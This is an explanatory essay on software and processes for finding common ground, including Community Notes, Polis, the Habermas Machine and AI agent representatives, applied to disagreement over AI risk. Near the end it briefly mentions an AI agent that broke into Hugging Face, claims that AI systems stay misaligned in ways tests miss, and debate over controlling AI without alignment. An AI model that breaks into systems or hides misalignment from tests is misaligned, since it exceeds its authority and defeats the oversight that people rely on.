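| Note's helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.45 |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for a right-leaning one, which matches how they voted. Viewpoint explains nearly all of the note's support, so the formula attributes little of it to helpfulness. For the bridging note, the formula predicts 0.8 and 0.9 and attributes most of the support to helpfulness. The old rule would have published the partisan note and rejected the bridging one, while the new rule does the opposite.

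Real scores are somewhat lower, because the software effectively starts each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. With 100 ratings, the bridging note would score about 0.41, just enough for X to show it. With 50 ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.38, which is too low.

### Few notes, and late ones

This caution protects readers from notes that the first few raters happened to favour, but it makes the system slow. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Among unpublished notes that failed only the helpfulness test, about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Meta publishes 6% of the notes on its version. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims received a visible note, according to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*.

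Published notes do have an effect. In survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, seeing a note improved accuracy by making people less likely to agree with a misleading claim. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes research in which people of all political views trusted notes more than bare warnings such as "Checked by factcheckers". Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, found that posts got 46.1% fewer reposts after a note appeared, but only 11.6% fewer over their whole life, because most of the sharing had already happened. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing Community Notes had reduced engagement with misleading posts overall.

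AI may ease the shortage of ratings. Since 2025, X has let AI accounts write notes, though people still rate them. The R Street Institute (2026) calculates that AI-written notes use 304 ratings for every successful correction, compared with 908 for human-written notes.

The formula also assumes that disagreement runs along a single line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note a position on two lines instead of one. The first line corresponded to left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second line but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful.

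A tool could mistakenly find common ground on AI risk if it grouped people the wrong way. If it sorted them by party, it would count a statement as common ground when worried Democrats and worried Republicans both liked it, even if every sceptic rejected it. To find common ground between sceptics and worried people, it would have to estimate people's viewpoints from how they rate claims about AI.

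### Mapping opinion with Polis

Polis is open-source software that lets members of a large group submit short statements and vote on each other's by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. The software then groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that every group accepts and those that divide them. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives, describes the result as a picture of the disagreement rather than a single consensus statement.

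*Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, by Kroner Dale, Darshana Narayanan and Megill, used Polis to survey more than 1,000 Americans, who cast 87,317 votes. The software found two groups. The larger, with 773 people, strongly favoured regulation. The smaller, with 273, contained more Republicans, was more optimistic about AI and worried somewhat more about government overreach. If everyone in the larger group and nobody in the smaller one accepted a statement, it would have 74% support, but Polis wouldn't present it as common ground. Both groups agreed that social media should label posts made by AI, that children should learn critical thinking before using AI, and that "AI must be regulated to prevent misuse".

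The survey shows that people with different attitudes to AI already shared some opinions, but it does not show that Polis brought them closer together. It also provides little evidence about views on catastrophic risk. Participants considered privacy, regulation, deepfakes, jobs and education the most important topics, and someone with a p(doom) of zero could accept every statement above. *Community Voices on AI* (Civic AI Conference, 2026) reports that 61 attendees used Polis at a 2026 Oxford conference on AI and civic life. Of these, 97% agreed that people should always be able to reach a human being in government services, but that opinion has no bearing on extinction either.

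### A machine that drafts the compromise

The Habermas Machine goes further and writes a statement for the group to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on thousands of people in Britain, usually in groups of five. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions. A discussion works as follows:

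1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The software holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and keeps the winner.
3. After several such elections, the real members rank the winning drafts, and the software applies the same voting rule.
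4. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The machine writes revised versions, and the group ranks those too.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that each simulated election has 16 drafts and that the real members choose among four winners.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator.

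Tessler and colleagues also measured whether the groups converged. They subtracted the share of members on the smaller side of a question from the share on the larger side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge, so exposure to other views can't explain the change. The cause may be mediation in general rather than AI, because groups converged similarly when they preferred the human mediator's statement.

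The machine also worked with a representative sample of 200 people who met online for three weekly sessions. The share who agreed that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The AI dispute is probably more like the prison question than like Brexit, at least among people who haven't yet tied their opinion of AI to a party.

### Deliberating about rules for AI

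In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss the issue in small groups, and then survey them again. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes one from October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. The lab compared participants with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of the news. The subject was a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, so the poll measured opinions about consumer protection rather than catastrophic risk.

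The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults that summer about five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Respondents found the argument that regulation could harm innovation fairly persuasive, but majorities of both parties still supported all five.

Few people have time to deliberate about every question that AI raises. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could deliberate for them. 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, let an agent interview them and then speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for letting a single AI decide.

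People also changed their preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part in person and 13.9 after an agent had represented them. These averages include movement both towards and away from other people's preferences, so they don't show whether people came closer to agreement.

In a separate test with simulated people, agents gained influence over the final budget if their instructions told them to write more or cooperate less. If sceptics and worried people used such a system to negotiate AI policy, the side whose agents were told to cooperate less could gain an advantage unrelated to its arguments.

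### Less divided is not the same as less hostile

Almost all the effects so far concern opinions or satisfaction. The evidence on hostility comes mainly from Community Notes, and it is discouraging. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared raters before and after Twitter abandoned the 84% rule. Afterwards, raters split less cleanly into two partisan camps, and a score measuring this split fell from 0.740 to 0.649. But they disagreed more often, and the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%.

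Bertani and colleagues can't be sure that the new rule caused either change, because the number of contributors was growing and Twitter was changing in other ways. The extra negativity may reflect convenience rather than hostility, since contributors have to build up a record as raters before they can write notes, and it is easier to mark a bad note as unhelpful than to verify a good one. However, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites evidence that a visible note leads readers to post more negative, angry and disgusted replies to the misleading post.

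There is little evidence about how long any of these effects last. The weakening of the camps on Community Notes is the most durable, having developed gradually over the seven months after the change. Tessler and colleagues surveyed people immediately before and after the discussions, so the eight-point rise in agreement could have disappeared within a week. Anthis and colleagues also measured budgets right after each process. The effects of political chatbots mostly faded within months, which is a reason to expect the same of these effects until someone measures them over a longer period.

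Hohnen-Ford and colleagues question whether convergence should be the goal. A person who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to it. Their prototype, CONSIDER, aims instead to help a single user understand their own values better by presenting a coherent opposing view. The reasoning comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be right, may be partly right, or may at least force people to understand why they reject it. The paper describes the design and its risks but offers no evidence yet that CONSIDER makes people clearer about their values or less hostile.

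### A compromise on p(doom) may be wrong

Two camps that disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe can agree on a figure halfway between their estimates and still be wrong. This differs from a disagreement about the voting age, where people can settle on 17 and no later discovery will prove them wrong.

The Habermas Machine would be a poor way to find the right figure. It doesn't check facts, so if all five people in a group are misinformed, it can produce a statement that is well written but also misinformed. Its groups also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, so the result would depend partly on who took part. Four sceptics and one worried person would probably end up more sceptical, and a group with the opposite split would probably end up more worried.

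A group can also agree by avoiding the question, as the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction did by giving no probability. Anthis and colleagues ran into this problem when they first had agents write policies in ordinary prose. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. They switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces people to give something up. A common-ground tool for AI risk would need to force a similar trade-off, for example by asking people how long they would delay a useful medicine in exchange for more safety testing.

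Community Notes is a partial exception, because it deals with facts and seems to get most of them right. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Raters can check whether a note's sources support it. The same method could help people agree on checkable parts of the AI dispute, such as what an AI agent did when it broke into Hugging Face, though it can't settle what will happen by 2100.

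### Opposed forecasts, shared policies

People may not need to agree on p(doom) to agree on what to do. In 2025, three of the people who wrote "AI 2027" published a joint article in Asterisk with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* openly describes how far apart their forecasts are. The three "AI 2027" writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

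They nevertheless agreed on a substantial list:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI systems must not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should evaluate AI systems both during and after training, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
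- Governments should build up their own technical expertise.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

This includes the specific claim that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. Many of the doubters Vael Gates interviewed would have disputed that claim.

Both sides can support the policies on this list largely because most of them have few downsides and bring other benefits. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. Based on the forecasts from the 2023 project, the median sceptic would expect it to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.012 percentage points, and the median concerned participant would expect 2 points. Both could support it if it had few downsides and also helped to prevent fraud or hacking. The sceptic would have much less reason to support it if it meant halting AI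 development for years, and the list doesn't include a pause. A few sceptics might still support one, since some in that project considered even a 1% risk far too high.

Agreement on the list also hides a disagreement about whether the list is enough. Kapoor and Narayanan think other ways of controlling AI can limit the harm if alignment fails. The other three expect those controls to fail once AI greatly surpasses people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

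The five reached their agreement without special software. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, who then revised it until they thought it represented their views. The Habermas Machine automates much the same cycle. But the five had already chosen to talk to each other, and there appears to be no study of whether the article made its readers less hostile or changed their opinions.

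Their shared forecasts also give a reason not to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. All five thought AI probably still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution already makes that forecast look wrong.

The article grew out of a workshop where several of its writers had spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. That makes it easier for them to cooperate now, but it also means the next few years may provide little evidence of which side is right. They said they were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.
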